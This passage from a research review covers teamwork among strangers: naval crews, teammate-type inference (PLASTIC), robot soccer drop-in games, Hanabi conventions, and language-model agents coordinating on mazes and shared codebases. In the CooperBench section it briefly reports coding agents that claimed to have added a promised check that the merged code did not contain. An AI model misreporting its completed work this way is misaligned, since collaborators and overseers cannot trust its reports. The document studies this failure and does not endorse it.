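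If people speak only when asked and give one reply per request, the ratio of messages giving information to requests for it is 1. A higher ratio means that people volunteered some information. The best teams averaged 1.97 and the weakest 1.65, so for every 100 requests, the best teams volunteered about 97 messages and the weakest about 65. The best teams were expected to volunteer more, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.099).

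Leaders of the best teams, however, had a much lower ratio than leaders of the weakest teams (0.84 against 2.36). Both groups passed on information at almost the same rate, about once every two minutes, but leaders of the best teams asked for it more than twice as often. Sperry suggests that they knew better what to ask. A low ratio can therefore occur because nobody anticipates the leader's needs or because the leader asks good questions. The best teams also acknowledged messages more often and probably talked more overall.

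Junior members of the weakest teams asked each other to carry out actions 0.45 times a minute, compared with 0.17 in the best teams. Sperry gives the example of warning an approaching aircraft, which a team had to do when it was 25, 15 and 10 miles away. If the person responsible remembers the leader's original order, nobody needs to prompt them. Otherwise, a colleague has to give a reminder before each warning.

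Entin and Serfaty theorise that good teams shift towards unprompted messages as the work gets harder. Sperry's figures do not show this shift. The average ratio rose from 1.67 in the opening minutes to 2.29 by the end in the quiet scenarios, but fell from 2.09 to 1.45 in the busy ones. People under pressure may have stopped noticing what their colleagues needed when it would have helped most. Butchibabu, Sparano-Huiban and colleagues (2016) nevertheless cite three studies, including Entin and Serfaty's, as showing that teammates who mostly anticipate each other's needs perform better.

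Volunteered information can also be wrong. On the Vincennes, junior crew members reported that the approaching aircraft was descending and speeding up. The officer who passed this on didn't check the display in front of him, which would have shown it climbing. A leader's summaries carry a similar risk, because people may keep quiet about things that contradict them. Sperry describes an earlier experiment from the same naval programme in which regular updates on the leader's assessment reduced the need for other messages but increased errors. Green recommended warning team members not to withhold disagreement just because the leader has given a summary.

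### When the game is out of sight

Sport makes coordination without speech unusually easy. Teammates know the rules, want the ball to go in the same direction, and can see it and most of the players. But in the naval simulator, much of what mattered was on separate screens. An officer who identified a fighter had to say so, because colleagues could not tell by looking. Hospital staff also have to tell each other what they have decided, because a nurse across the room cannot see that a doctor has decided to change a drug.

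Players also find out quickly whether they have understood each other. If the man in the pick-up game throws the ball behind the newcomer, he knows within a second that he misjudged her speed, and he can correct the next pass. The naval teams often didn't get this feedback, because the designers left it unclear whether an aircraft had been hostile, partly to make the scenarios realistic. A team that had misjudged an aircraft could go into the next scenario without knowing it.

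## Can a program work out what kind of teammate it has been given?

A program that already has some idea of how teammates behave can use a new teammate's first few actions to predict the next, just as a basketball player who has seen a new teammate pass twice in a row starts to expect a third pass. In simulated soccer, one program usually recognised its teammates within a few minutes of play, but it had practised with every team it might meet. Programs do worse with teammates unlike any they have practised with, and in one test from 2026 they showed almost no sign of adapting.

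The classic method uses teammate types. Each type models one way a teammate might behave by giving a probability for each action the teammate could take next. The program starts with a probability for each type. Whenever the teammate acts, the program raises the probability of the types that made that action likely and lowers the others. It then chooses the action that works best on average with the types that now look plausible.

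### What two passes reveal

Suppose a soccer program has three types for a teammate who has the ball. A dribbler passes 10% of the time, a mixed player 30% and a passer 80%. The program has no reason to favour any of them, so each starts with a probability of one third. The teammate then passes. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of each type is

$$P(\text{type} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{type}) \times P(\text{type})}{P(\text{pass})}.$$

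Because the three types started equally likely, the passer's new probability is 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.8), or 0.67. The table also shows the probabilities if the teammate passes again.

| | Dribbler | Mixed player | Passer | Chance that the next action is a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| After one pass | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| After two passes | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

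The last column averages the three passing rates, weighted by how likely each type is. If running forward is worthwhile only when a pass is more likely than not, the program should hold its position at first and start running after a single pass. It can make that decision while still far from certain what kind of teammate it has.

A teammate might fit none of the types, for example by always passing when a defender is close and otherwise always keeping the ball. If a defender is close on 10 of the first 20 occasions, the program records ten passes. That is far too many for a dribbler and rather few for a passer, so the program gives the mixed player a probability of 94%. It then estimates the chance of a pass at about a third in every situation, although this teammate's choice depends entirely on whether a defender is close.

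The 94% only means that the mixed player fits better than the other two types. A real mixed player would pass ten or more times out of 20 only about 5% of the time, so also checking how well that type fits on its own would give reason to doubt it. Adding a type that pays attention to defenders would solve this case, but nobody can list every way a teammate might behave.

### A more forgiving update

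Bayes' theorem can also rule out a type that is nearly right. Suppose one type always passes near the goal, and the real teammate does so 99 times out of 100. The first time the teammate keeps the ball, the type's probability drops to zero and stays there. A type that acts at random would keep a probability above zero, even though it predicts the teammate much less well.

Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, describe a method, PLASTIC, that avoids this. If a type gave probability $p$ to what the teammate just did, PLASTIC multiplies the type's current probability by

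$$1 - \eta\,(1 - p)$$

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number $\eta$ can be at most 0.5, so no multiplier is ever below one half. With $\eta = 0.5$, a pass gives the dribbler, the mixed player and the passer multipliers of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.90. Their probabilities become 0.26, 0.31 and 0.43 after one pass, and 0.20, 0.28 and 0.53 after two. The passer needs seven passes in a row to reach the 0.86 that Bayes' theorem gives after two.

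Besides being slow, this rule can settle on the wrong type. Barrett and colleagues write that it is guaranteed to settle on the teammate's true type if the program has that type. This holds for types that always do the same thing in the same situation, but not for the three types here. If a mixed player passes on 30 of 100 occasions, the program with $\eta = 0.5$ ends up giving a 94% probability to the dribbler, whereas Bayes' theorem would identify the mixed player almost with certainty. The rule favours the type that gave the highest average probability to what happened. The dribbler wins by 0.66 to 0.58 because it assigns such a high probability to the 70 occasions without a pass. The mistake is harmless in this example, since the program should hold its position with either type.

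### How PLASTIC did in tests

PLASTIC comes in two versions. PLASTIC–Model plans during play by simulating many possible futures. It draws a teammate type for each one according to the current probabilities, then takes the action that tends to turn out best. PLASTIC–Policy suits games that are too complicated to simulate well. It learns a separate way of playing with each team it practises with. When it joins a new team, it works out which practice team the new one most resembles and plays as it learned to play with that team.

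Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC–Model on a pursuit game in which four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey on a 20-by-20 grid. Students had written 29 teams of predators for a course, without being told about ad hoc teamwork. PLASTIC–Model replaced one predator, using only four simple handwritten models of teammate behavior. Its teams caught the prey an average of 13.36 times in 500 steps, compared with 9.97 times when the fourth predator behaved like its teammates.

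The students' predators did not match any of the four types exactly, so a poor fit seems to matter less here than it did with the teammate who watched for defenders. One likely reason is that every sensible predator heads for the prey, so even a rough model predicts many of its moves correctly. But PLASTIC–Model also planned ahead, and some of the students' programs may have planned badly, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from recognising teammates.

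The soccer test is better on this point. A few attackers tried to score against a few defenders, and each attack lasted at most 50 seconds. PLASTIC–Policy practised for 100,000 attacks with each of seven teams, most of them entrants in a 2013 robot soccer competition. It then joined one of the seven without being told which one. Barrett and colleagues compared it with a program that had learned a single way of playing from the same practice. With four attackers against five defenders, PLASTIC–Policy scored significantly more often from the third attack on. Both programs had practised equally, so the advantage must have come from telling the teams apart.

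Another program tried out the seven ways of playing and gradually favoured whichever scored most. It needed about 12,000 attacks to overtake the program with a single way of playing. PLASTIC–Policy was much faster because it learned from every movement its teammates made rather than waiting for goals. After five attacks, it ranked the right team first 90% of the time.

The paper's abstract describes these seven teams as previously unknown, but the program had practised with all of them. The soccer result is therefore about recognising familiar teams, unlike the pursuit result, which involved strangers.

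### Pick-up games for robots

RoboCup, an annual robot soccer competition, has tested programs with unfamiliar teammates. *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, 2014) describes pick-up games in three leagues, one with physical robots about 57 centimetres tall and two in simulation. Each team combined players from several laboratories, and the players did not know who their teammates were.

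A player's score was the average goal difference of the sides it played on. In the league with physical robots, three judges also gave each player up to ten points for teamwork, with instructions not to mark down a clumsy robot that cooperated well. One entrant, B-Human, came first on both measures.

Goal difference is a fair measure only over many games, because in a few games a player may get good teammates by luck. In the two-dimensional simulation, the team AUTMasterminds came last of nine in the competition, which had only seven games. When MacAlpine and colleagues replayed the contest over 4,200 games, it came third.

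The replays also showed that a strong team's program can play very badly with unfamiliar teammates. WrightEagle had won the main two-dimensional competition, but it came last in the pick-up replays, and its sides lost by 6.2 goals on average. MacAlpine and colleagues couldn't explain this because they couldn't see how other entrants' programs worked. They could experiment only with their own player, from the team UT Austin Villa. The table shows how four versions of that player did in 630 games of the three-dimensional league. The standard error of each average is about 0.07.

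| Version of the player | Average goal difference |
|---|---|
| Dribbles but never kicks | 1.370 |
| As entered in the competition | 0.784 |
| Leaves the kick-off to others, even if nobody is there to take it | 0.676 |
| Chooses its role according to where its teammates are | 0.568 |

The player did much better when it never kicked the ball, which was the best of the four strategies and meant relying less on strangers. UT Austin Villa had won the world championship in the two previous years, so its player was probably more skilful than most of its teammates, and a kick might give the ball to one of them.

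In the two-dimensional league, a player that adapted to its teammates' roles averaged 1.66 goals, compared with 1.47 for a version with a fixed role, but a difference that small could easily be luck.

MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, tried to separate teamwork from skill. They first estimated skill by having a whole team of copies of one player face a whole team of copies of another. If $r(a,b)$ is the average goal difference when copies of $a$ play copies of $b$, there are $N$ players in the contest, and each side has $K$ of them, then player $a$'s teamwork score is

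$$T(a) = D(a) - \frac{1}{K(N-1)} \sum_{b \neq a} r(a,b),$$

where $D(a)$ is its average goal difference in pick-up games. The subtracted part is the goal difference that skill alone would predict. The sum is divided by $K$ because each player is only one of $K$ on its side.

To check the teamwork score, they built five pairs of players, each pair matched in walking speed. One player in each pair left the ball to a teammate who was closer, and the other went for it anyway. The predicted goal difference, based on skill alone, was 0.183 for both players in the fastest pair. The considerate one achieved 0.204, for a teamwork score of 0.021, and the other achieved 0.109, for a score of −0.074. All five considerate players had higher teamwork scores than all five inconsiderate ones.

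MacAlpine and Stone adjusted the measure, which tended to overrate weak players, and applied it to the 2015 contest. UT Austin Villa came first with 0.375. Its player was designed to avoid running into teammates, while most of the low scorers got in their teammates' way when going for the ball. Staying out of the way is a plausible, modest lesson about playing with strangers, but the researchers belonged to the winning team, so their idea of good teamwork may have shaped both the player and the measure.

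A team of copies can also do well because its members are used to each other. Such a team would look very skilful, but the program would get a low teamwork score when it played with strangers. So the score partly measures how much worse a program does when its teammates are no longer copies of itself.

### Why practising with copies isn't enough

Researchers often train a program by having it play with copies of itself, which they call self-play. To test whether it can work with others, they use cross-play, in which they pair it with partners trained separately. Many programs do very well in self-play but badly in cross-play.

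The standard example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards in the right order. During self-play, a program may learn to give a hint about red to mean "play your newest card", whatever its colour. This works with a copy of the program, but a partner from another training run may have learned that the same hint means "throw your oldest card away". Hu, Lerer and colleagues found that programs with excellent Hanabi scores in self-play scored far lower in cross-play, even when the same method had trained both partners.

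Such conventions also arise outside games about hints. Wang and colleagues trained teams for a chasing game and for battles in the computer game StarCraft II, and found that even teams trained by the same algorithm learned incompatible conventions.

A program can also score low in cross-play because a stranger leads it into situations that never came up in self-play, where it plays badly whoever its partner is. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier criticism that common tests mix up this problem with not knowing a partner's conventions. The two need different remedies, since wider practice would prepare the program for unfamiliar situations even if it learned nothing about other players' conventions.

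One remedy is to train the program with varied partners. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues introduced a method that trains several partners from different random starting points and keeps earlier, less skilled copies of each, so the program has to cope with different habits and skill levels. But one response may suit partners that behave differently, such as ten partners who take different routes to the same place. Later methods therefore look for partners that each require a different response.

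Other-Play, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues proposed in 2020, is meant to stop programs from forming arbitrary conventions. In the lever game, ordinary self-play rewards two copies for settling on, say, the third of the nine identical levers. Other-Play secretly reshuffles the labels of those nine for one of the copies during training. A program that always picks the third lever now rarely matches its partner, while the odd lever still earns 0.9 every time, so the program learns to choose the odd one. In Hanabi, the researchers reshuffle the colours, so giving red a secret meaning no longer helps.

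Other-Play requires the designer to know which things are interchangeable, and it doesn't address conventions based on real differences. It also works best when the partner was trained the same way. If the partner comes from ordinary self-play and always picks the third lever, a program that sticks to the 0.9 lever earns nothing. A person would notice after a round or two and switch to the third lever, which requires adapting to the partner during play.

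### Recognising teammates with a limited view

PLASTIC could see the whole grid, but a robot in a warehouse or a collapsed building can see only part of its surroundings. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) tested a newcomer that sees only the 25 squares around it, in chasing and collecting games with up to about a million possible states. The newcomer uses a neural network, trained on its own past experience, to estimate the probability of each known combination of team and task. It then blends the behaviours it learned for those combinations, weighting each by its probability.

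Ribeiro and colleagues scored two versions of the program on a scale where 0 is the performance of a player who acts at random and 1 is that of an original team member. One version reached at least 0.90 in 10 of 12 settings and the other in 11. These scores overstate how well the program did, because random players are extremely slow. In one collecting game, the original team took 9 steps on average, compared with 34 for the team with the program and 412 for the team with a random player. The program scored 0.94 even though its team took more than three times as long as the original team.

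The program also only has to recognise teams and tasks it already knows. This makes it a successor to the soccer version of PLASTIC, though it has much less information about the game.

### Adapting during a single encounter

Jing and colleagues tested whether programs can adapt to partners they have never met. In the task, two cooks with a limited view of the kitchen prepare and deliver dishes, earning points for correct deliveries and losing them for wrong ones. Programs trained on records of other agents learning can improve at solo tasks from one attempt to the next just by taking their earlier attempts into account. The researchers trained programs on records of agents learning to cook with 80 different partners. Each program then cooked for 100 rounds with a handwritten partner unlike those in its training.

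| Program | New partners in familiar kitchens | New partners in new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO, trained on the same records | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

The programs hardly did better than random actions in familiar kitchens, and they did worse in new ones. Their scores stayed flat over the 100 rounds. Larger models, longer memories and information about the partner's actions did not solve the problem. In one wide kitchen, with the partners that needed the most help, the first two programs averaged −18.0 and −23.4 points, while a cook acting at random scored 0.

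However, the test makes improvement hard to see. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the first two programs scored exactly 0 with the two least capable kinds of partner and exactly 40 with the most capable kind. The most capable partners could do nearly all the work alone, so even random actions scored almost 40 with them. With the least capable partners, the programs had little to learn from because they went 100 rounds without scoring a point. The flat scores in the wide kitchens are stronger evidence that the programs did not improve, because results there varied.

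The handwritten partners were also deliberately very different from the ones in training. By contrast, the strangers a basketball player joins have at least learned the game from other people. The result shows that these programs fail when partners differ this much, but they might still adapt to milder differences.

### What a teammate can do and what it wants

A type describes how a teammate behaves in one task, so it may be useless in the next. But a teammate who can't lift heavy objects will have the same difficulty in any task that requires lifting them. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that estimates a partner's abilities and carries the estimate over to new tasks.

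After each task, the program makes 500 guesses about which abilities the partner has. For each guess, it simulates how the pair would have done the task, and it keeps the guesses whose simulations look like what happened. If most of the remaining guesses include an ability, the program assumes the partner has it.

Tisnikar and colleagues tried this in a simulated household, where a robot and a partner tidied up together and the partner could correct the robot's actions. At first, the partner corrected about 75% of them. After five tasks, a partner that could do most things corrected less than 30%, and one that could do little corrected less than 5%. The less capable partner was probably easier to predict because it had fewer options.

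The program did less well in a cooking game with several equally good ways to make a dish. It learned to stop giving its partner impossible jobs, but corrections remained almost as frequent with two of the three kinds of partner. The problem is the same as in the lever game, because knowing that a partner can chop both onions and tomatoes doesn't reveal which they will chop first.

Tisnikar and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of 15 people playing the game. The simpler version got 46% to 75% of the abilities wrong, while an improved version, which simulated many possible ways of doing each task, got 27% to 39% wrong. For two of the three kinds of partner, the improved version seems little better than assuming that the partner could do everything. These partners seem to have lacked just three of the ten abilities, so that assumption would have been wrong about 30% of them,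 compared with 29% and 27% for the improved version.

Even a capable teammate may have a different goal. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* adds this possibility to two common test games. In one, a newcomer that wants the reward in a particular corner gets 1 if its teammate also goes there, or it can get 0.2 without help by going to a central square. It can't move again after reaching either, so it should go to the corner if the chance of its teammate joining it is above 20%, and to the centre otherwise.

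The paper's program learns separately how to reach each goal and which goal to choose, and it scored higher than the competing methods in both games. Its teammates gave a noisy signal of their goals, so it did not have to infer them from behaviour alone. Trying to predict the teammate's actions helped more when this signal revealed less.

### Several newcomers at once

All these programs join a team alone. When several join together, they also have to coordinate with each other, as in the three-player game that Wang and colleagues describe. Their program, POAM, was an early attempt to learn such coordination. Each newcomer condenses what it has seen so far into a list of numbers, and is trained to predict from that list what all its teammates see and do. It also uses the list to choose its own actions.

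The number of newcomers varied from game to game. POAM usually scored higher than programs designed for a lone newcomer or for a team under one designer's control. Its summaries of teammates also helped it play with teams it had not met in training. But the newcomers were all alike and couldn't send each other messages, so this was an easier problem than when three companies each send two different robots.

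### How this compares with people

Programs can clearly recognise a familiar style of play from a few actions, as human players do. The soccer test shows that this improves results when nothing else changes. However, the program needed 700,000 practice attacks and had to know the right style already. A person in a pick-up game can adjust to a speed or habit they have never come across before. The work on abilities moves towards this by building up a picture of a new partner from many small facts, without needing past experience of a similar partner.

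The strategies that did well in the robots' pick-up games often didn't model teammates. A player that stays out of its teammates' way only needs to see where they are. This fits Silva and colleagues' view that players coordinate by responding to what they can see. The result may also just reflect how crude robot soccer was at the time, when avoiding collisions was already an advantage.

In most of these tests, the teammates also didn't learn. PLASTIC's teammates reacted to where it was on the field, but they never changed how they played based on what it had done before. People all adjust to each other at once, which can make coordination harder, as when two people in a corridor keep stepping aside in the same direction. It can also make coordination much easier, because a good passer soon learns where the newcomer likes to receive the ball.

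A newcomer in basketball can help her teammates read her by making simple, early runs that show what she is about to do. Most of these programs only try to read their teammates. Their designers don't train them to be easy to read, and they don't ask questions. The three-dimensional pick-up league in 2013 offered its players a shared format for reporting their own positions and the ball's. UT Austin Villa's player could track how accurate each teammate's reports were and ignore the unreliable ones, but no other team used the format.

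## Can language-model agents that have never met work together?

Language-model agents can ask a new teammate what it plans to do, which most of the programs in the earlier tests could not. But in tests published between November 2025 and January 2026, two agents usually did worse as a pair than one did alone, even when both ran on the same model. By May 2026 the gap was much smaller on one coding benchmark, and pairs with a leader and a shared task list did slightly better than a single agent.

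Two copies of a model had the same training, so they are not complete strangers. Pairs of different models are a better guide to how well strangers would work together, but fewer experiments use them.

### Two halves of a maze

*The Collaboration Gap*, from November 2025, tests 32 models on a task borrowed from research on human conversation. Two agents each get a text map of the same six-by-six maze. Each map hides about half of the squares, but together the two maps show the whole maze. The agents talk until they reach the goal or use up their 50 turns, and both must agree on each move before it counts. Nobody tells them how to describe a square or who should propose the next step. Another language model then reads the conversation and works out the route they agreed on.

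If the shortest route from start to goal takes $a$ steps, and the agents stop $b$ steps short of the goal, their score is

$$\frac{a-b}{a}.$$

A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route gets 0.75.

To separate teamwork from skill at mazes, the researchers also had each model work alone, first with the whole map and then with both half-maps. About half of the models were nearly perfect with the whole map. About a third did clearly worse with the two half-maps, so they had trouble just combining the information. Nearly all did worse when a second copy of the model held the other half.

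The loss varied widely. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.99 and reached the goal 97% of the time. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini, which could solve these mazes alone, scored 0.39 and reached the goal 1% of the time.

Some pairs failed because they never agreed on what their words meant. One Grok 3 agent gave coordinates as (row, column) without saying so, and its partner read them as (column, row). The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same squares in either order, so at first neither agent had any reason to notice the mismatch.

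### Who speaks first

The table gives average scores for some of the pairings.

| Opened the conversation | Replied | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 |
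| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 |

A weak model usually did better when paired with a strong one, but not as well as the strong model, even though the strong model could veto every bad move. Mixing models from different companies didn't always hurt. When Gemini opened, Gemini and Claude did better together than either did with a copy of itself. Claude's score with itself is too low, though, because its copies sometimes split up to explore separately, which the grading method couldn't track.

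In most pairings, the result also depended on which model sent the first message. When o3 went first, it set out a coordinate system, gave its position and requested the squares it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini's opening messages explained little more than the symbols on its map. When o3 replied to one of these, it partly copied the looser style and planned only the next few steps.

The researchers tested the effect of the opening more directly by letting o3 begin a conversation with a weaker model and then replacing o3 with another copy of that weaker model. One message from o3 raised the score substantially, even though o3 had seen only half of the maze by then and so couldn't have given away the route. Bringing o3 in later to help two weak models worked less well the longer they had already been talking.

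This resembles the finding that a flight crew's first conversation predicts how well it will perform. The maze evidence is better in one way, because the researchers chose who would open the conversation and kept the pair the same, whereas Ginnett's captains differed in many ways besides their briefings.

The mechanism is only partly the same, however. A good opening can settle how a team of people or programs will describe things. A captain's briefing also shows the first officer whether it is safe to object, but nothing like that can explain the maze result, because o3's message still helped after o3 had gone. Language models also have the whole conversation in front of them each time they write, so they can easily copy an early format. The closest human parallel is probably the conversation research that the maze came from, in which two people have to agree on how to describe positions.

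### Two agents, one codebase

Programming is closer to the work that companies give to agents. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 652 pairs of features for 12 open-source software libraries. In one pair, the first feature lets users modify images and the second adds backups, and both require changes to the same piece of code. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time but can't look at each other's work. When both have finished, the researchers merge the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

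The table compares pairs of agents with a single agent that builds both features alone. Each pair is two copies of the same model, and the scores are from January 2026.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Across all five models, pairs passed 46% fewer tasks than single agents. (The paper's abstract gives a drop of 30%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Larger teams did even worse. On a set of 46 tasks, teams of two passed 68.6%, teams of three passed 46.5% and teams of four passed 30.0%.

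Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed attempts and classified the causes. They attributed 42% of the failures to wrong expectations, in which an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. Another 32% were broken commitments. For example, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done, but the merged code did not contain it. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as an agent asking which approach its partner preferred and getting no answer. These shares are rough because somebody had to judge each cause from a transcript.

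Letting agents message each other didn't raise the pass rate. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, yet pairs passed 17.1% of tasks on average with messages and 17.6% without. Messages did help most models avoid editing the same lines. But one pair that had agreed exactly who would edit which lines still failed, because the agents never discussed what values their code should use.

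Communication mattered much more in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (June 2026), which tested teams of three agents in a survival game where they explore, build and fight. When the researchers cut off communication, the coordination score of a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents fell from 17.5% to 5.3%. The tasks may explain the difference. In the game, agents often have to act on the same target at the same moment, and a short message about where and when is enough. Two programmers have to agree on how their code will fit together, which takes longer to explain and is harder to check.

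### What changed by late 2026

In May 2026 the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), published results for a newer model, GPT-5.5.

| Arrangement | Passed |
|---|---|
| Two equal agents | 329 of 645 (51%) |
| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) |
| A lead and a member, with a task list and a scratchpad | 390 of 636 (61%) |

Two equal agents now passed only 8% fewer tasks than one agent, compared with 42% fewer for GPT-5. The improvement can't all be attributed to the better model, because these agents also ran in a different program and could fetch each other's code. Fetching code also introduced a new failure. In 32% of pairs, both agents ended up with identical code, often because each had copied the other's work and one feature had disappeared.

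The led team did only slightly better than one agent. Sixteen of the 652 tasks are missing from the team's total, and if they all count as failures, its pass rate falls to 60%. In a smaller comparison that month, CooperBench (2026) reported that a led team passed 29 of 50 tasks and one agent passed 28.

The highest percentage comes from *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026). Its two-agent teams, which also followed rules that software enforced, passed 371 of 469 tasks, or 79%. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 61%, because Du and colleagues left out 183 tasks that they considered broken. The led teams in May passed more tasks, 390, out of nearly the full set. The fairer comparison is between a team and a single agent that ran on the same model. Of 47 tasks, the team passed 28 and the single agent 26.

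### Assigned roles

None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving agents roles. The May 2026 teams with a leader also had a task list and a scratchpad for notes, and the leader combined the two agents' code at the end. Any of these could have produced the gain.

A further test suggests that the leader alone was not enough. CooperBench removed one feature at a time on a set of 50 tasks. The full team passed 31 of 50, compared with 20 of 48 without the task list and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. Two equal agents had passed 25 of 50, so a team with a leader but missing either record did no better than a team with no leader. *team-harness ablation report (flash, codex/gpt-5.5)* (ProKil, 2026) lists only one run of each version, and the numbers could easily change in a second run. Still, the result fits what happened at City Hospital, where staff had clear roles all along but worked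 faster once they could see who shared their patients.

Which model gets which role also matters. In the survival game, a team of one Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior. When the researchers rotated the roles and Gemini became the miner, the score rose to 8.6%. The same three models averaged 11.9% when each played with copies of itself.

### Shared rules

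A shared written rule has the clearest direct test, which used a small game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026) describes a game for two agents in which Alice sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can spend 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the pair a net 5 points. She can also switch a light on or off without losing points, but the two have never agreed what the light means. Either player can also give up for a small reward.

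Suppose Alice uses the light, and the chance that Bob reads it the way she intends is $q$. The average result, if he guesses, is

$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10,$$

which beats the safe 5 only if $q$ is above 0.75. With two equally natural readings, $q$ is 0.5 and the average is zero, so she should remove the wall.

Pairs of different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro decided that "on" naturally meant cat, while GPT-5.2 decided that it meant dog. GPT-5.2 also lacked a stable habit that its own copies could rely on. It usually removed the wall, but when the researchers told it that its partner was the same model, it nearly always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw.

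Hayler and colleagues then added the same short text to every agent's instructions, telling them to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could swap for an equally good one. The agents consistently removed the wall and collected their 5 points. Only the text had changed, and the models came from different companies, so this shows that the text helps strangers work together, at least in this game.

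In games where partners could work out a convention as they went along, the rule kept them choosing the safe option. It also barely helped agents that had to write a complete strategy as code in advance. An airline would decide that "on" means cat, and its crews would collect 10 points every time. Hayler and colleagues couldn't set a convention like that because they wanted a rule that works in games nobody has seen yet.

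Using a newer model doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they had more time to reason, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Du and colleagues studied larger software projects, where teams of agents proposed rules after running into trouble, such as requiring a second agent to review any change to a shared interface. The researchers then gave some of these rules to new teams on new projects, without the old teams' code or memories. All the new teams ran on GPT-5.6 Terra. Teams without the rules scored 25.4% for correct program behaviour, and teams that could read them scored 34.6%. Teams whose software also enforced the rules, for instance by choosing a reviewer or refusing untested changes, scored 41.2%.

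This is the closest equivalent to giving strangers an airline's manual, and it seems to help. But part of the benefit probably has nothing to do with teamwork, because reviewing and testing are good habits for anyone who writes code. Similar rules also raised the score of an agent working alone by 6.8 points on another benchmark.

A protocol can also fail to help. The GPT-5.5 teams that had a leader passed 61% of tasks with a written protocol for working together and 62% without it. Under the protocol, leaders spent time chasing members to mark finished items as done.

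### Briefings and read-back

Neither the maze study nor the January coding study compares teams that must hold a briefing with teams that don't. The closest evidence is the single message from o3, which works like a good briefing, although o3 sent it after the agents had started the task.

Coding pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had conflicting edits 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. The difference held at most levels of difficulty. But the agents chose whether to plan, and those that planned may have been doing better anyway. Fewer conflicts also didn't mean more passes in this study. To test a briefing properly, researchers would have to require half the pairs to agree on how their features will fit together before either agent writes any code.

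Read-back is poorly suited to agents that communicate in text. People repeat a message back to catch mishearing, but a written message arrives exactly as the sender wrote it. Agents can still misunderstand the message, and repeating the same words may not reveal that. If one agent writes "(1,2)" and the other writes "(1,2)" back, neither will notice if they mean different squares. If the second agent replied "first row, second column" instead, the mistake would be exposed.

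The evidence on confirmation is indirect. Khatua and colleagues noticed that when coding agents successfully divided the work, both had explicitly accepted the division. In the mazes, the rules required both agents to agree on every move, but many pairs still failed. Neither study had a comparison group without confirmation. Confirmation also can't help when the other agent breaks a promise, so Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents show evidence, such as the actual line of code.

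### Information nobody asked for

Coding agents whose edits did not conflict sent about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 for agents whose edits did conflict. This resembles the naval research finding that the best teams volunteered slightly more information than the weakest. Khatua and colleagues treat the questions as a symptom of trouble, since agents that are already struggling have more to ask.

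An experiment from November 2026 comes closer to a direct test. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents half of a calculation each. One had to add up the digits of 861298 (34), the other those of 659838 (39), and both had to report the product of the two sums (1,326). Neither agent knew the other's number or that another agent existed. Each could store notes in a place that the instructions presented as its own, but the two agents shared it.

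With GPT-6 Astra, each agent typically saved its half, checked the notes again, found an unfamiliar entry with the right name and used it. Both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when another researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description. They never did when each had private notes.

The instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting" made most of the difference. In both versions of the experiment, agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs with the instruction and in 1 of 50 without it. Without the instruction, they still looked at the notes at the start, but the other half wasn't there yet. Other models varied in whether they saved their half, and some never did.

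The experiment shows that posting information early is useless if nobody looks at it later, so a team that relies on volunteered information needs rules for both sending and reading it. These agents were writing notes to themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that they can anticipate what a colleague needs, as the naval officers learned to do.

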